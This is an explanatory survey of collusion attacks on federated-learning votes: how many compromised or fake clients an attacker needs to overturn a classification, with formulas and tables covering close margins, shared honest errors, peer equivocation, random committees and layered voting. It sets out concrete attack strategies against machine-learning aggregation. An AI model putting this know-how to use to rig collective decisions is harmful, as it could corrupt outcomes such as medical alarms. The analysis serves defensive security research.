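# Collusion among federated clients: how many an attacker needs to control a vote, and why coordinated false reports are hard to detect

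## How separate models reach one decision, and what collusion means

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that its holders keep to themselves. The participants, or clients, may be phones, cameras, hospitals or servers. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result, but not the data, to a central server, which combines the results and sends back an improved model. McMahan and colleagues coined the term in 2016, with phones and similar devices in mind. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues later distinguished two settings in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019). Cross-device learning uses very large numbers of phones or other devices, up to ten billion, each of which will probably take part only once. Cross-silo learning typically involves 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, most of which take part in every round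 of training. According to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), the most prominent systems in production are cross-device; Google's Gboard keyboard is the usual example.

After training, the clients may still have to agree on one answer. *Proof of Swarm Based Ensemble Learning for Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes such a case. Five edge devices (small computers close to where the data arise), which could be monitors in five hospitals, have jointly trained a model that sorts heart signals into five classes, N, V, Q, F and S. N usually stands for a normal beat, and V for one that begins in the ventricles. Each device has then adjusted the shared model to its own data, so the five models now differ. When all five classify a new signal, devices 1 and 2 answer N, device 3 answers V, device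 4 answers Q and device 5 answers F.

A device's label is the class it names. The device's model assigns every class a probability, called its confidence score. Device 3's scores are 0.5 for V, 0.3 for Q, 0.1 each for N and F, and zero for S. A full report contains all five scores, which sum to one. A shorter report may contain only the label, or the label and its score. The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns many reports into one result. It may count labels, average the scores for each class, or take a median. In the example, N wins a simple count with two of the five votes. This is a plurality (more votes than any other class) but not a majority, which would take three. The margin is the winning class's lead, among honest reports, over the class the attacker wants to win. Here it is one vote if the attacker prefers V, Q or F, and two if the attacker prefers S.

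### Training, distillation and inference

Clients can mislead a federated system while it trains, while it learns from their predictions, or while it answers a live question. A single client can do much more in some of these cases than in others.

In ordinary training the clients send model parameters, the long lists of numbers that determine how a model behaves, and the standard method averages them. Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, write out why a plain average gives no protection. Let $n$ clients send parameter vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and suppose that the attacker controls client $j$ and wants the average to equal some vector $\tilde{w}$. The client sends

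$$w_j = n\tilde{w} - \sum_{i \neq j} w_i .$$

When the server averages the $n$ vectors, the honest contributions cancel, leaving $\tilde{w}$. One client can do this, however many others there are, because nothing limits the size of the numbers it may send. To control the average exactly, the attacker must know what the others sent, but without knowing that it can still ruin the average by sending enormous numbers. Researchers have since proposed many rules that discard or dampen outlying updates, and other researchers have found ways around most of them.

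In federated distillation, clients send the server predictions instead of model parameters. *Who to Trust?* (2025) describes the usual steps. Each client trains a model on its private labelled data, then runs it on an unlabelled public dataset that all clients share and sends the predictions to the server. The server aggregates them into soft labels, which give each example a probability for every class instead of a single answer, and returns these to the clients for further training. In the variant that Roux and colleagues study, the server also trains its own model on the aggregated predictions.

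A malicious client in this scheme can no longer send arbitrary numbers, since anything but a list of probabilities that sum to one would give it away at once. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious, the average prediction for an example is

$$\bar{Y} = \alpha \bar{Y}_B + (1-\alpha)\bar{Y}_H ,$$

where $\bar{Y}_B$ is the average of the malicious predictions and $\bar{Y}_H$ that of the honest ones. The malicious clients therefore move the result away from $\bar{Y}_H$ by $\alpha$ times the distance between the two averages, and two probability vectors are never more than $\sqrt{2}$ apart. By simple arithmetic, one malicious client among 20 can change the averaged score of any class by at most 0.05. Its effect on the server's model is also indirect, because it has to pass through the training.

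Federated inference involves no further training. The clients keep their finished models, and a server sends them all the same question and combines their predictions into one answer. The five heart monitors also perform federated inference, although they broadcast their reports to one another instead of using a server. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a family of methods that earlier papers had introduced under other names, such as edge ensembles and one-shot federated learning.

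The same limit on each report holds in federated inference, but it protects less. A false prediction in distillation spoils part of one training example among many, whereas in inference it directly affects the answer a user receives. Dhasade and colleagues give an example in which three honest clients produce average scores of $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for three classes, so the first class wins. If the averages shift to $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$, $\tfrac12$ and $\varepsilon$, the second class wins, and this shift can be made as small as one likes by choosing a small enough $\varepsilon$. An attacker who can barely move the average can therefore still reverse a close decision. In their setting the malicious clients may also change from one question to the next, so the server cannot rely on a client's past record. Roux and colleagues, by contrast, assume that identities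 stay fixed over all rounds.

The discussion below focuses on distillation and inference. There is much more research on poisoned parameters, and most of the vocabulary comes from it, but applying its numerical results to votes requires justification.

### Faulty, Byzantine, compromised and fake clients

A client can send a wrong report without anyone intending it. Avent and colleagues list data-preparation bugs, noisy training labels and unreliable devices among the non-malicious failures. The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing and describes a client that may send anything, through fault or malice. Where clients report to each other, a Byzantine client may send different reports to different peers. The concept describes the worst case, whatever the motive, so a rule that withstands a given number of Byzantine clients also withstands the same number of broken or dishonest ones.

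An attacker can gain a malicious client by taking over a genuine participant (a compromised client) or by creating an additional identity (a fake client, or Sybil). Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treat the two alike and count the devices the attacker controls. The two affect a vote differently. If the attacker takes over a monitor that would have reported N and makes it report V, N loses a vote and V gains one, so N's lead over V shrinks by two. A fake monitor that reports V shrinks the lead by one and also adds a voter.

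Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) found in *Fake or Compromised?* that papers about poisoning by compromised clients usually assume the attacker holds less than 1% of all clients, while papers about fake clients assume more than 10%. These assumptions fit different systems. Gboard and Siri have protections against fake participants, so an attacker must compromise real phones. An application built on third-party code may lack such protections, which would let an attacker simulate many phones on a single computer. Mozaffari and colleagues also describe a hybrid case, with security cameras and Wi-Fi routers as examples, in which the attacker compromises a few real devices, trains a generative model on their data, and uses the synthetic data to make a larger number of fake clients behave plausibly.

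In a consortium of five hospitals, the members know each other, so an attacker would struggle to get an invented sixth hospital admitted. But each real member holds a fifth of the votes. Avent and colleagues point out that an adversary who controls one client may be insignificant among millions of phones but have an enormous impact among a few organisations.

### Independent lying and collusion

Suppose two of the five monitors report falsely. If they choose wrong classes independently, one may report Q and the other F, which splits the false votes. If both report V, that class gets two false votes. Collusion means that malicious clients choose their reports together to serve one aim. In training, Avent and colleagues distinguish coordination among clients in a single round from coordination between earlier and later participants. They warn that collusion can make poisoned updates more effective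 and harder to detect.

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, draw the line formally. Let $P_i$ be what malicious client $i$ knew before the current round and $K_i$ everything it knows when it composes its report. The clients are non-collusive if, for every pair $i$ and $j$,

$$(K_i - P_i) \cap (K_j - P_j) = \emptyset ,$$

so that they share no private information while they prepare the attack. A common objective is compatible with this definition, and so is a common piece of malware that installs the objective on every device.

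This definition seems too narrow for votes. Malware that carries the instruction "report N whenever the model finds V" would make every infected monitor cast the same false vote without any communication between them. Mouri and colleagues would count that as a non-collusive attack. Here it counts as collusion, because somebody chose the reports together in advance. The distinction makes more sense for parameters, where colluders benefit from comparing their honest updates before they craft a false one, than for labels, which leave little to craft.

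Malicious clients may also give the same false report without coordinating. In one of the attacks that Dhasade and colleagues tested, each malicious client looks only at its own scores and reports the most probable class other than the true one. If the clients' models are similar, many of them will report the same wrong class.

### What the attacker knows and wants

An attacker benefits most from knowing the honest reports. Roux and colleagues assume that malicious clients see every honest prediction before they send their own. Fang and colleagues include a scenario in which the attacker knows the data and the model on every device, but they concede that this is rare in practice and use it to estimate the most an attack could achieve. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) distinguishes attackers who can intercept the honest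 reports, those who know only how many honest clients there are, and those who don't know even that.

Although it is a strong assumption that an attacker knows all of the other clients' training data, it is often reasonable to assume that it knows all their votes. For example, the heart monitors broadcast their reports to the whole network, and nothing in the procedure Raza and colleagues describe stops a device from waiting for the other four reports before sending its own.

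The attacker may also know the aggregation rule. Fang and colleagues point out that an operator might publish it for transparency, and they found that attacks designed against one rule worked against others to varying degrees. In a vote, knowing the rule helps colluders agree on a target. Dhasade and colleagues tested a second version of their runner-up attack, in which the malicious clients can compute the group's uncorrupted result. They then all report the wrong class that came closest to winning in that result, instead of each choosing a class from its own scores.

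An attacker may want one specific wrong answer or any wrong answer. Someone who wants a dangerous heartbeat to pass without an alarm needs the verdict N. Someone who wants to discredit the system can choose whichever wrong class is nearest to winning, which never takes more clients than forcing a specific answer and often takes fewer. The literature uses "targeted" and "untargeted" in two ways. Avent and colleagues call an attack targeted if it changes a model's behaviour on a small set of inputs and untargeted if it lowers accuracy overall. They note that in research on adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a model), a targeted attack aims for one specific wrong class and an untargeted attack aims for any wrong class. Only the second usage applies to a vote on a single signal.

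### The claim of 2022

Raza and colleagues proposed Proof of Swarm, a voting procedure for the heart monitors in which outvoted devices move to their next choice until the group agrees. They wrote that an attacker "needs to compromise a majority of the edge models, which is expensive and complex". But they added that colluding clients might have more advanced ways to work together and broadcast false labels or false confidence scores, and left this for further investigation. Their experiments measured accuracy, running time and the number of rounds on 1,000 test signals, and did not include a device that reported falsely.

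Fang and colleagues, Roux and colleagues, and Dhasade and colleagues all assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. This honest-majority assumption is common in the field, and no rule is expected to protect a group in which the dishonest outnumber the honest. But an attack can succeed even when most clients are honest. In 2019, Fang and colleagues used fewer than half of the clients to raise the error rate of a model that reads handwritten digits from 0.11 to 0.75, although the server used a rule designed to resist such attacks. Their experiment concerned model parameters, so it doesn't establish whether the same is true of votes.

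More recently, Mouri and colleagues have also argued that collusion is impractical. They say a successful poisoning attack typically needs about 20% of the clients, which is well short of a majority but still means coordinating 200,000 devices among a million participants. Their own attack still uses compromised devices and only removes the communication between them, so their objection applies more to coordinating many clients than to controlling them.

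The 2022 claim states how many clients an attacker needs and how hard they are to get, but leaves open whether collusion can be detected. One statement can be true without the other. Raza and colleagues are right about the number whenever all five monitors agree, as they did on most of the test signals, because an attacker then needs three of them under a simple count. In the worked example, however, N led with only two votes, so an attacker may well need fewer than three to overturn the result. The difficulty of the attack depends on the number of clients needed and on whether the attacker can invent them or has to break into real ones, so an answer for phones may be wrong for hospitals. Collusion is detectable if someone who sees only the reports can tell the colluders' reports from honest ones. Three of the five honest monitors in the example disagreed with the winning label and with each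 other, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a report is false.

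## How many votes an attacker needs

An attacker who casts more than half of all votes wins any simple count, whatever the honest clients report. But to win a particular count, an attacker only has to overcome the margin among the honest votes, which is often small enough for a minority to do so because honest clients disagree or make mistakes.

### Overcoming the margin

Suppose that 100 clients classify an image and that, without an attack, 55 would report class A, 35 class B and 10 class C. The attacker wants B to win, but B trails A by 20 votes. Each compromised client that would have reported A takes one vote from A and adds one to B, so compromising 11 of them gives B a win by 46 votes to 44. Compromising 10 would only tie the vote at 45 each. If the attacker adds fake clients instead, A keeps its 55 votes, so B needs 21 fake clients to reach 56.

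That is true only of clients that would have supported the leader. Compromising a client that would have reported C gains B one vote and costs A nothing, and compromising one that would have reported B anyway changes nothing at all. If the attacker converts $x$ supporters of the leading class and gains $y$ votes in other ways, the target overtakes a lead of $m$ votes when

$$2x + y > m .$$

In the example, the 11 compromised clients are 11% of the group, and the 21 fake ones are 17% of the enlarged group. The attacker needs to control a majority of the clients only when the honest clients are unanimous. It must then compromise 51 of the 100 clients or add 101 fake ones, either of which gives it just over half of the votes.

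Voting theorists call the first kind of attack bribery and the second control by adding votes. *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?* (Xia, 2012) analyses both in one framework. Their term "margin of victory" can be confused with the lead. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) defines it as the smallest number of voters who would have to change their votes to change the outcome. In the example, the lead is 20 and the margin of victory is 11.

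Among the five monitors, N has two votes, and V, Q and F have one each. An attacker who wants V to win needs to compromise only device 1, which gives V two votes and leaves N with one. To make S win, which no device reported, the attacker needs to compromise two devices. An attacker who adds fake monitors instead needs two for V and three for S. Raza and colleagues wrote that compromising a single model cannot normally alter the final consensus easily, but on this signal compromising one device out of five is enough to change the result of the first count. Their procedure continues after that count, and the extra rounds can change how many devices the attacker needs.

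The margin depends on how many honest clients oppose the attacker's aim, which may be far fewer than the total. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) tested an extreme case in which ten honest clients jointly trained a model to read handwritten digits, each holding examples of only one digit. When two fake clients joined with images of 1 labelled as 7, the finished model read 96.2% of 1s as 7s. With one fake client, the figure was 35.9%. Two were enough because only one honest client held correctly labelled 1s. Accuracy on the other digits barely fell. These figures don't carry over to votes, where clients that know nothing about a class still report something, but two colluders could similarly outnumber the only hospital that has seen a rare rhythm.

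### When honest clients are sometimes wrong

Honest mistakes do part of the attacker's work. Consider a large two-class vote in which each honest client is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, while every malicious client votes for the wrong class. Let $\alpha$ be the malicious share of all $n$ clients. On average the right class receives $(1-\alpha)pn$ votes and the wrong class receives $(1-\alpha)(1-p)n + \alpha n$. The two are level when

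$$(1-\alpha)(2p-1) = \alpha, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{1}{2p} .$$

With 1,000 clients and $p = 0.8$, the threshold is 375 malicious clients. The other 625 cast an average of 500 right votes and 125 wrong ones, and the 375 false votes raise the wrong class's total to 500. The following table gives this threshold for several values of $p$, along with two variants calculated the same way.

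| Chance $p$ that an honest client is right | Malicious share of all clients | Fake clients per 100 honest ones | Share to compromise if all of them would have voted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16.7% | 20 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 60 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 44.4% | 80 | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 50% |

The malicious share in the second column is the same for fake and compromised clients, provided that the attacker chooses which clients to compromise without regard to how they would have voted. The absolute numbers differ, however. Against 1,000 genuine clients with $p = 0.8$, an attacker needs to compromise 375 of them or add 600 fake ones.

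The last column is lower because 75 of those 375 clients would have been wrong anyway, so only 300 of the false reports make a difference. But an attacker who controls only 300 clients must know in advance which ones will be right. A more realistic attacker controls 375 and leaves the 75 wrong reports unchanged. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) describes a man-in-the-middle attack that would make this possible, in which the attacker poses as the server to collect a sensor's true report, then sends the server a false one in the sensor's name. This lets the attacker see each report before deciding whether to change it. The attacker must still control 375 clients, but there are fewer false reports to notice.

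The threshold describes an average, so an attacker exactly at it wins about half the time. Chance matters little in a vote of 1,000 clients. With $p = 0.8$, an attacker who holds 335 of them wins about one vote in a thousand, and one who holds 415 loses less than one in a thousand. Chance matters much more in a group of five. With the same $p$, a two-class vote goes wrong 5.8% of the time if all five clients are honest. One malicious client raises this to 18.1%, two raise it to 48.8%, and three can dictate the result. A consortium of hospitals of that size therefore doesn't really have a threshold below which it is safe, because each member the attacker takes over makes a wrong answer considerably more likely.

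### What agreement on a target adds

With more than two classes, malicious clients gain by choosing the same wrong one. Suppose there are $K$ classes, and that honest clients spread their errors evenly over the $K-1$ wrong ones, so that each wrong class receives a share

$$q = \frac{1-p}{K-1}$$

of the honest votes. If the malicious clients all vote for one wrong class, that class draws level with the right one when

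$$(1-\alpha)p = (1-\alpha)q + \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{p-q}{1+p-q} .$$

For ten classes and $p = 0.8$, $q$ is about 0.022 and $\alpha$ is 43.75%. If the malicious clients instead scatter their votes evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class receives only a ninth of them:

$$(1-\alpha)p = (1-\alpha)q + \frac{\alpha}{K-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{1}{Kp} .$$

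This gives 87.5%. At that point, the right class gets 10% of all votes, all from the honest eighth of the clients, and each wrong class also gets 10%. Against 1,000 honest clients, an attacker needs 778 fake clients if they agree on a class and 7,000 if they don't. The 7,000 also can't choose the result, because chance determines which of nine nearly equal classes comes out ahead.

Attackers therefore need far more than a majority to win unless they coordinate, which only requires them to agree on one class.

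The coordinated threshold falls quickly when honest clients are often wrong. With ten classes and $p = 0.4$, most honest clients are mistaken, but the right class still wins clearly in an honest vote, with 40% of the votes against under 7% for each other class. An attacker needs about 25% of the clients to overturn this result. Among 1,000 clients, the 750 honest ones cast 300 votes for the right class and 50 for each wrong class, so the attacker's 250 votes bring the target class level at 300.

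### Attackers who pool what they know

In a two-class vote there is only one wrong class, so malicious clients cannot split their votes among several. An attacker who always wants the verdict N can vote N without knowing the right answer, but one who wants the group to be wrong in either direction has to work it out first.

Engineers have studied this problem in sensor networks, where each sensor decides whether a signal is present and a fusion centre combines the decisions. Rawat, Anand and colleagues (2011), in *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, analysed the limits of one application, in which radios judge together whether a licensed user is occupying a frequency. The usual measure of an attacker's strength is the minimum share of Byzantine sensors that blinds the fusion centre. A blind centre learns nothing from the reports, so no rule for combining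 them can improve on what it knew beforehand. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) puts this share at one half. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) repeats the figure for large networks, which can decide reliably unless more than half of their sensors are Byzantine.

That figure depends on what the Byzantine sensors know. Suppose each has only its own reading, which is right with probability $p$, and reports the opposite. A report from a randomly chosen sensor is then right with probability $(1-\alpha)p + \alpha(1-p)$. For any $p$ above one half, this equals one half only when $\alpha$ is one half. The Byzantine sensors' readings are wrong as often as the honest ones', and reporting the opposite of a wrong reading gives a correct report.

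Malicious sensors can do more damage if they compare readings before they report. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) explains why. If each member of a group is right with probability above one half, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. With eleven sensors that are each right with probability $p = 0.8$, the majority is right 98.8% of the time. A large group of colluders can therefore treat their majority reading as the truth and all report the opposite. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the sensors is malicious, a randomly chosen report is then right with probability $(1-\alpha)p$, which falls to one half when $\alpha = 1 - 1/(2p)$.

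This is the same threshold as for the simple count, and it now limits every other rule too. At $p = 0.8$, attackers who act alone need 50% of the sensors to blind the centre, while those who pool their readings need 37.5%. At that share, every report is as likely to be right as wrong, whichever class is true, so no other way of combining a single round of labels would help. The calculation assumes that the two classes are equally easy to recognise and that the centre cannot tell which sensors are malicious. A centre with past records or other outside information could do better.

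### Close votes and the square root of n

Condorcet also remarked in 1785 that each voter has very little influence when a great many vote. Xia (2022) quotes the remark in *The Impact of a Coalition* and calculates how little. A coalition's influence depends on how its size compares with the square root of the number of voters, as Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) established in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*.

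Procaccia and Rosenschein studied scoring rules, in which each voter gives points to the options according to rank. A simple count is the scoring rule that gives one point to a voter's first choice and none to the rest. In their model, $B$ manipulators join $N$ truthful voters, as fake clients would. In a simple count, the manipulators cannot change the outcome if the leading option is ahead by more than $B$ votes, so their influence depends on how often the lead is smaller than that. With two options, the lead is a sum of $N$ independent contributions of $+1$ or $-1$. Chance makes such a sum vary by roughly $\sqrt{N}$, so the probability that it lands between 0 and $B$ is at most a constant times $B/\sqrt{N}$. A coalition much smaller than $\sqrt{N}$ therefore almost never matters in a large vote. For this result, Procaccia and Rosenschein assume a fixed number of options, voters who decide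 independently, and a minimum of real uncertainty about each vote.

If two or more options tie for the highest expected score, a coalition much larger than $\sqrt{N}$, though still a vanishing share of the voters, can almost always choose which of them wins. If one option has a higher expected score than all others, a coalition of this size almost always fails, because that option's lead grows in proportion to $N$ while the coalition grows more slowly. This part of the result also requires every truthful voter to follow the same probabilities.

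*Generalized Scoring Rules and the Frequency of Coalitional Manipulability* (Xia and Conitzer, 2008) extended the analysis to a class that includes nearly every voting rule in common use. Mossel and colleagues found that for coalitions of $c\sqrt{n}$ voters, the chance of success rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $c$ grows. Their result assumes that votes are independent and identically distributed, every possible ranking has some minimum probability, and every option keeps a real chance of winning. Under similar conditions, Xia's 2022 paper shows that each additional manipulator adds $1/\sqrt{n}$ to the chance of success, up to a constant factor, until the coalition reaches the order of $\sqrt{n}$.

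If 10,000 honest clients each choose between two classes at random with equal probability, the lead has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ votes. Without an attack, the attacker's preferred class wins half the time. With 100 fake clients voting for it, the class wins unless it trails by 100 or more votes among the honest clients, so it wins 84% of the time. With 200 fake clients, it wins 98% of the time. Compromising 100 of the 10,000 clients before they vote works about as well as adding 100. An attacker therefore needs only about 1% of the clients to win this vote 84% of the time, and that share shrinks as the group grows. With a million clients, the standard deviation is 1,000 votes, so 0.1% of the clients is enough.

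The next table shows how much this depends on the even split. It keeps 10,000 honest clients and 100 fake ones and varies the chance that an honest client votes against the attacker's class.

| Chance that an honest client opposes the attacker's class | Average lead to overcome | Attacker's class wins without an attack | It wins with 100 fake clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 0.505 | 100 | 16% | 50% |
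| 0.515 | 300 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 2,000 | practically never | practically never |

At 0.6 the attacker needs about 2,000 fake clients, which matches the 16.7% from the formula in $p$. The square-root result therefore applies to a narrow band of questions on which honest clients do little better than chance. Political scientists have reason to care about that band because parties compete for the middle and elections are often close. A classifier is useful only if most of its decisions fall well outside it.

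Xia's 2012 paper covers both situations in one theorem. For almost all common voting rules, the number of votes an attacker must change or add in a large election is almost always either zero, of the order of $\sqrt{n}$, of the order of $n$, or infinite because the goal is impossible. The theorem has no practical meaning for five monitors, and Xia acknowledges that it doesn't show how many voters are enough for it to hold or which of the four cases is most common.

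The choice of target also matters in a close race. Xia found that when $B$ is small, the probability of making the last-placed of $m$ options win is of the order of $(B/\sqrt{n})^{m-1}$. With five classes the exponent is four, so if $B$ is a tenth of $\sqrt{n}$, the chance of making the last-placed class win is of the order of one in 10,000, while the chance of changing the winner at all is of the order of one in ten.

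### Mistakes that honest clients share

Both the jury theorem and the formula in $p$ assume that honest clients err independently, which federated training makes less likely. The five heart monitors each adjusted the same jointly trained model, and Raza and colleagues gave every device training data from the same distribution, so a signal that confuses one monitor will probably confuse others.

Two systems of 1,000 clients that vote between two classes illustrate the effect. In both, each client is right on 80% of questions. In the first, errors are independent and every question is equally hard, so about 800 clients get each one right. In the second, all clients get the easy half of the questions right but only 600 get each hard question right, so the errors of any two clients have a correlation of 0.25.

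An attacker now compromises 200 clients, chosen at random. In the first system, the right class still wins every question by about 640 votes to 360. In the second, it wins the easy questions by 800 to 200 but loses the hard ones by about 480 to 520. With 20% of the clients, the attacker therefore decides half of all questions when errors are shared, but almost none when errors are independent. The threshold for controlling the hard questions is 16.7% of clients, although a calculation from average accuracy would give 37.5%.

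Testing the vote's accuracy wouldn't reveal this difference. Without an attacker, both systems answer practically every question correctly, because 600 votes beat 400 just as 800 beat 200, and individual clients are equally accurate in both. Only the vote margins differ. An operator who records the vote totals on a set of test questions can work out how many clients an attacker would need for each question, but can't do so from an accuracy figure such as the one Raza and colleagues report.

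With more than two classes, honest clients can also share a preference for the same wrong answer. If there are ten classes and half of the honest clients answer a question correctly while the other half spread their errors evenly, colluders need about 31% of all clients to make one wrong class win. If all the mistaken clients choose the same wrong class, the vote is already tied and a single fake client is enough. Such confusions are common because some pairs of classes look alike, and an attacker can find them by running any one client's model on examples. An attacker who only wants to discredit the system will choose questions where they occur, but one who needs a particular signal misread has to overcome whatever lead the honest clients give the correct answer.

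## How the voting procedure changes the number

A simple count relies on a trusted server that receives one report from each client, gives every report the same weight and announces one result. Many systems have no trusted server, ask only some clients, count votes in stages or give some clients more weight than others. Most of these changes lower the number of clients an attacker needs to control, sometimes to one.

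### Peers without a trusted server

The five heart monitors send their reports to each other, and each device counts the votes itself. If a device addresses each peer separately, as on most computer networks, a compromised one can send different reports to different peers, which is called equivocation. Suppose the attacker controls device 1 in the example where the devices choose N, N, V, Q and F, and device 1 sends each peer the label that peer chose. Device 2 then counts two votes for N, device 3 two for V, device 4 two for Q and device 5 two for F, so one compromised device is enough to make the four honest devices reach four different verdicts.

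To prevent this, the devices must first agree on what each of them reported. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that $n$ devices can do so despite $f$ Byzantine ones only if

$$n \geq 3f + 1 ,$$

provided that messages carry no signatures. Lamport later illustrated the problem with Byzantine generals. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered.

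With three generals, one traitor is enough to make agreement impossible. Suppose lieutenant B receives the order "attack" from commander A, while lieutenant C tells B that A ordered a retreat. Either C is lying or A gave two different orders, and B cannot tell which. If C is lying, A is loyal and B must obey him, so B has to attack whenever he receives these two messages. By the same reasoning, C has to retreat whenever A tells him to retreat and B reports an order to attack. A traitorous commander can therefore send "attack" to B and "retreat" to C, and the loyal lieutenants will do opposite things. Further messages don't help, because the traitor can keep up the pretence in every exchange.

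A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what they heard from the commander, and each follows the majority of the three versions he has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions and one false version. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they reach the same decision. The impossibility argument for three generals extends to larger groups if up to $f$ devices take the place of each general.

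Five monitors can therefore tolerate one liar, and tolerating two would take seven. But an agreement protocol only ensures that every honest monitor counts the same five reports, which may still be false. If device 1 consistently reports V, the protocol delivers that report to everyone and V wins with two votes. An attacker may thus need a different number of clients to split the group than to choose its answer.

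Digital signatures make equivocation much harder. If A signs an order to attack for B and an order to retreat for C, the lieutenants can compare the orders to prove that A is a traitor, then fall back on a default they agreed on beforehand. C also can't invent an order from A, because he can't forge A's signature. If messages also arrive within a known time, honest devices can agree on what was sent no matter how many liars there are. They still have to forward the signed reports to each other and compare them before counting them.

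Signatures don't prevent false reports. A compromised monitor can sign a false label with its valid key, and a fake client that the system has admitted can sign one with its own.

The one-third limit also applies, even with signatures, when nobody knows how long a message may take. A device then cannot wait for all $n$ reports, because the $f$ liars may never send theirs, so it must be able to decide after $n-f$. Two devices may decide from different sets of $n-f$ reports, which are only certain to share $n-2f$ senders. At least one shared sender must be honest, or the liars could support one decision in the first set and another in the second. This requires $n - 2f > f$, the same condition as before. With five monitors and two liars, two sets of three reports may share only one sender, and that sender may be a liar.

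### Committees drawn at random

A system with millions of clients usually selects only a few of them each round. *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) points out that random selection makes the malicious share vary from round to round, so a defence has to withstand many more malicious clients than you would expect from the overall share.

If $M$ of $N$ clients are malicious and the server draws a committee of $k$, where $k$ is odd, the probability that the malicious clients hold a majority of the committee is

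$$P = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \frac{\binom{M}{j}\binom{N-M}{k-j}}{\binom{N}{k}} .$$

When the committee is a tiny part of the whole, this is almost exactly the binomial probability with $\alpha = M/N$:

$$P \approx \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{k-j} .$$

With 30% malicious clients and a committee of five, exactly three members are malicious in 13.2% of draws, four in 2.8% and all five in 0.2%. Colluders therefore hold a majority in 16.3% of draws, although they would lose a vote of all clients by a wide margin if the honest ones agreed. The risk is lower in a small population. If three of only ten clients are malicious, they hold a majority only when the committee includes all three, which happens in 8.3% of draws.

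The following table keeps the malicious share at 30% of a large population and varies the size of the committee.

| Committee size | Colluders hold a majority in one draw | In at least one of 100 draws | In at least one of 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.3% | practically certain | practically certain |
| 11 | 7.8% | practically certain | practically certain |
| 21 | 2.6% | 93% | practically certain |
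| 51 | 0.14% | 13% | 74% |
| 101 | 0.0013% | 0.13% | 1.3% |

If the server draws a new committee for every question, the single-draw column gives the share of answers that the colluders can control. The last two columns matter when the attacker needs to succeed only once, for instance because anyone may resubmit a question until a committee the colluders control answers it.

These figures assume that honest members are always right. If each is right only 80% of the time in a two-class vote, a committee of five gives the wrong answer in 39% of draws, and a committee of 101 does so in about 11%. Larger committees also help only if the colluders would lose a vote of the whole population. If 60% of clients are malicious, they hold a majority in 68% of committees of five and in 98% of committees of 101.

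The draw must also be secret and fair. If an attacker learns who is on a committee of five before its members vote, and can compromise them in time, it needs only three of those five phones, out of millions. A fair draw is difficult because the server can only choose among available clients, so a fake client that is always online will be drawn more often than a real phone that its owner carries around and switches off.

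Valadi and colleagues conclude that a defence that discards a fixed number of suspicious reports can discard too few in some rounds and too many in others. Suppose that the server draws ten clients from a population that is 30% malicious, and discards five reports each time. On average, three of the ten clients are malicious, but 4.7% of draws include more than five, so at least one malicious report would remain. In a round with three malicious clients, the server would discard at least two honest reports. Valadi and colleagues note that these may come from clients with unusual data, whose contribution the model then never receives.

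### Votes in layers

Some systems divide their clients into groups. Each group votes, and the group results count as votes in a second round. Suppose 25 clients form five groups of five. An attacker who controls three clients in each of three groups wins those groups three votes to two, and wins the second round three groups to two. Nine of the 25 clients (36%) are therefore enough, even if all the others are honest and unanimous. In a single vote, the same nine would lose 9 to 16.

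A third layer, with five such blocks of 25, takes $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ clients out of 125, or 21.6%. In general, with groups of an odd size $g$ and $L$ layers, the attacker needs a share of

$$\left(\frac{g+1}{2g}\right)^{L} .$$

For very large groups this approaches one quarter with two layers and one eighth with three.

However, the attacker's clients must be in the right groups. There are 2,042,975 ways to choose nine of the 25 clients, and only 10,000 of these put three into each of three groups. An attacker who compromises nine clients at random therefore succeeds about 0.5% of the time. Even an attacker with a majority of 16 clients loses if ten of them fill two groups and the other six are spread evenly over the remaining three. Layered voting is dangerous mainly when the attacker can choose its clients' groups, for example when fake clients can register with any server.

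An attacker can also target the machine that collects a group's votes. *TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) describes a system for small connected devices in which each device sends its vote to a nearby edge server. The edge server sends its group's majority vote to a central cloud server, which combines the groups' results. Whoever controls an edge server can report any result for its group without compromising any device. With five equal groups, controlling three edge servers would have the same effect as controlling the nine devices.

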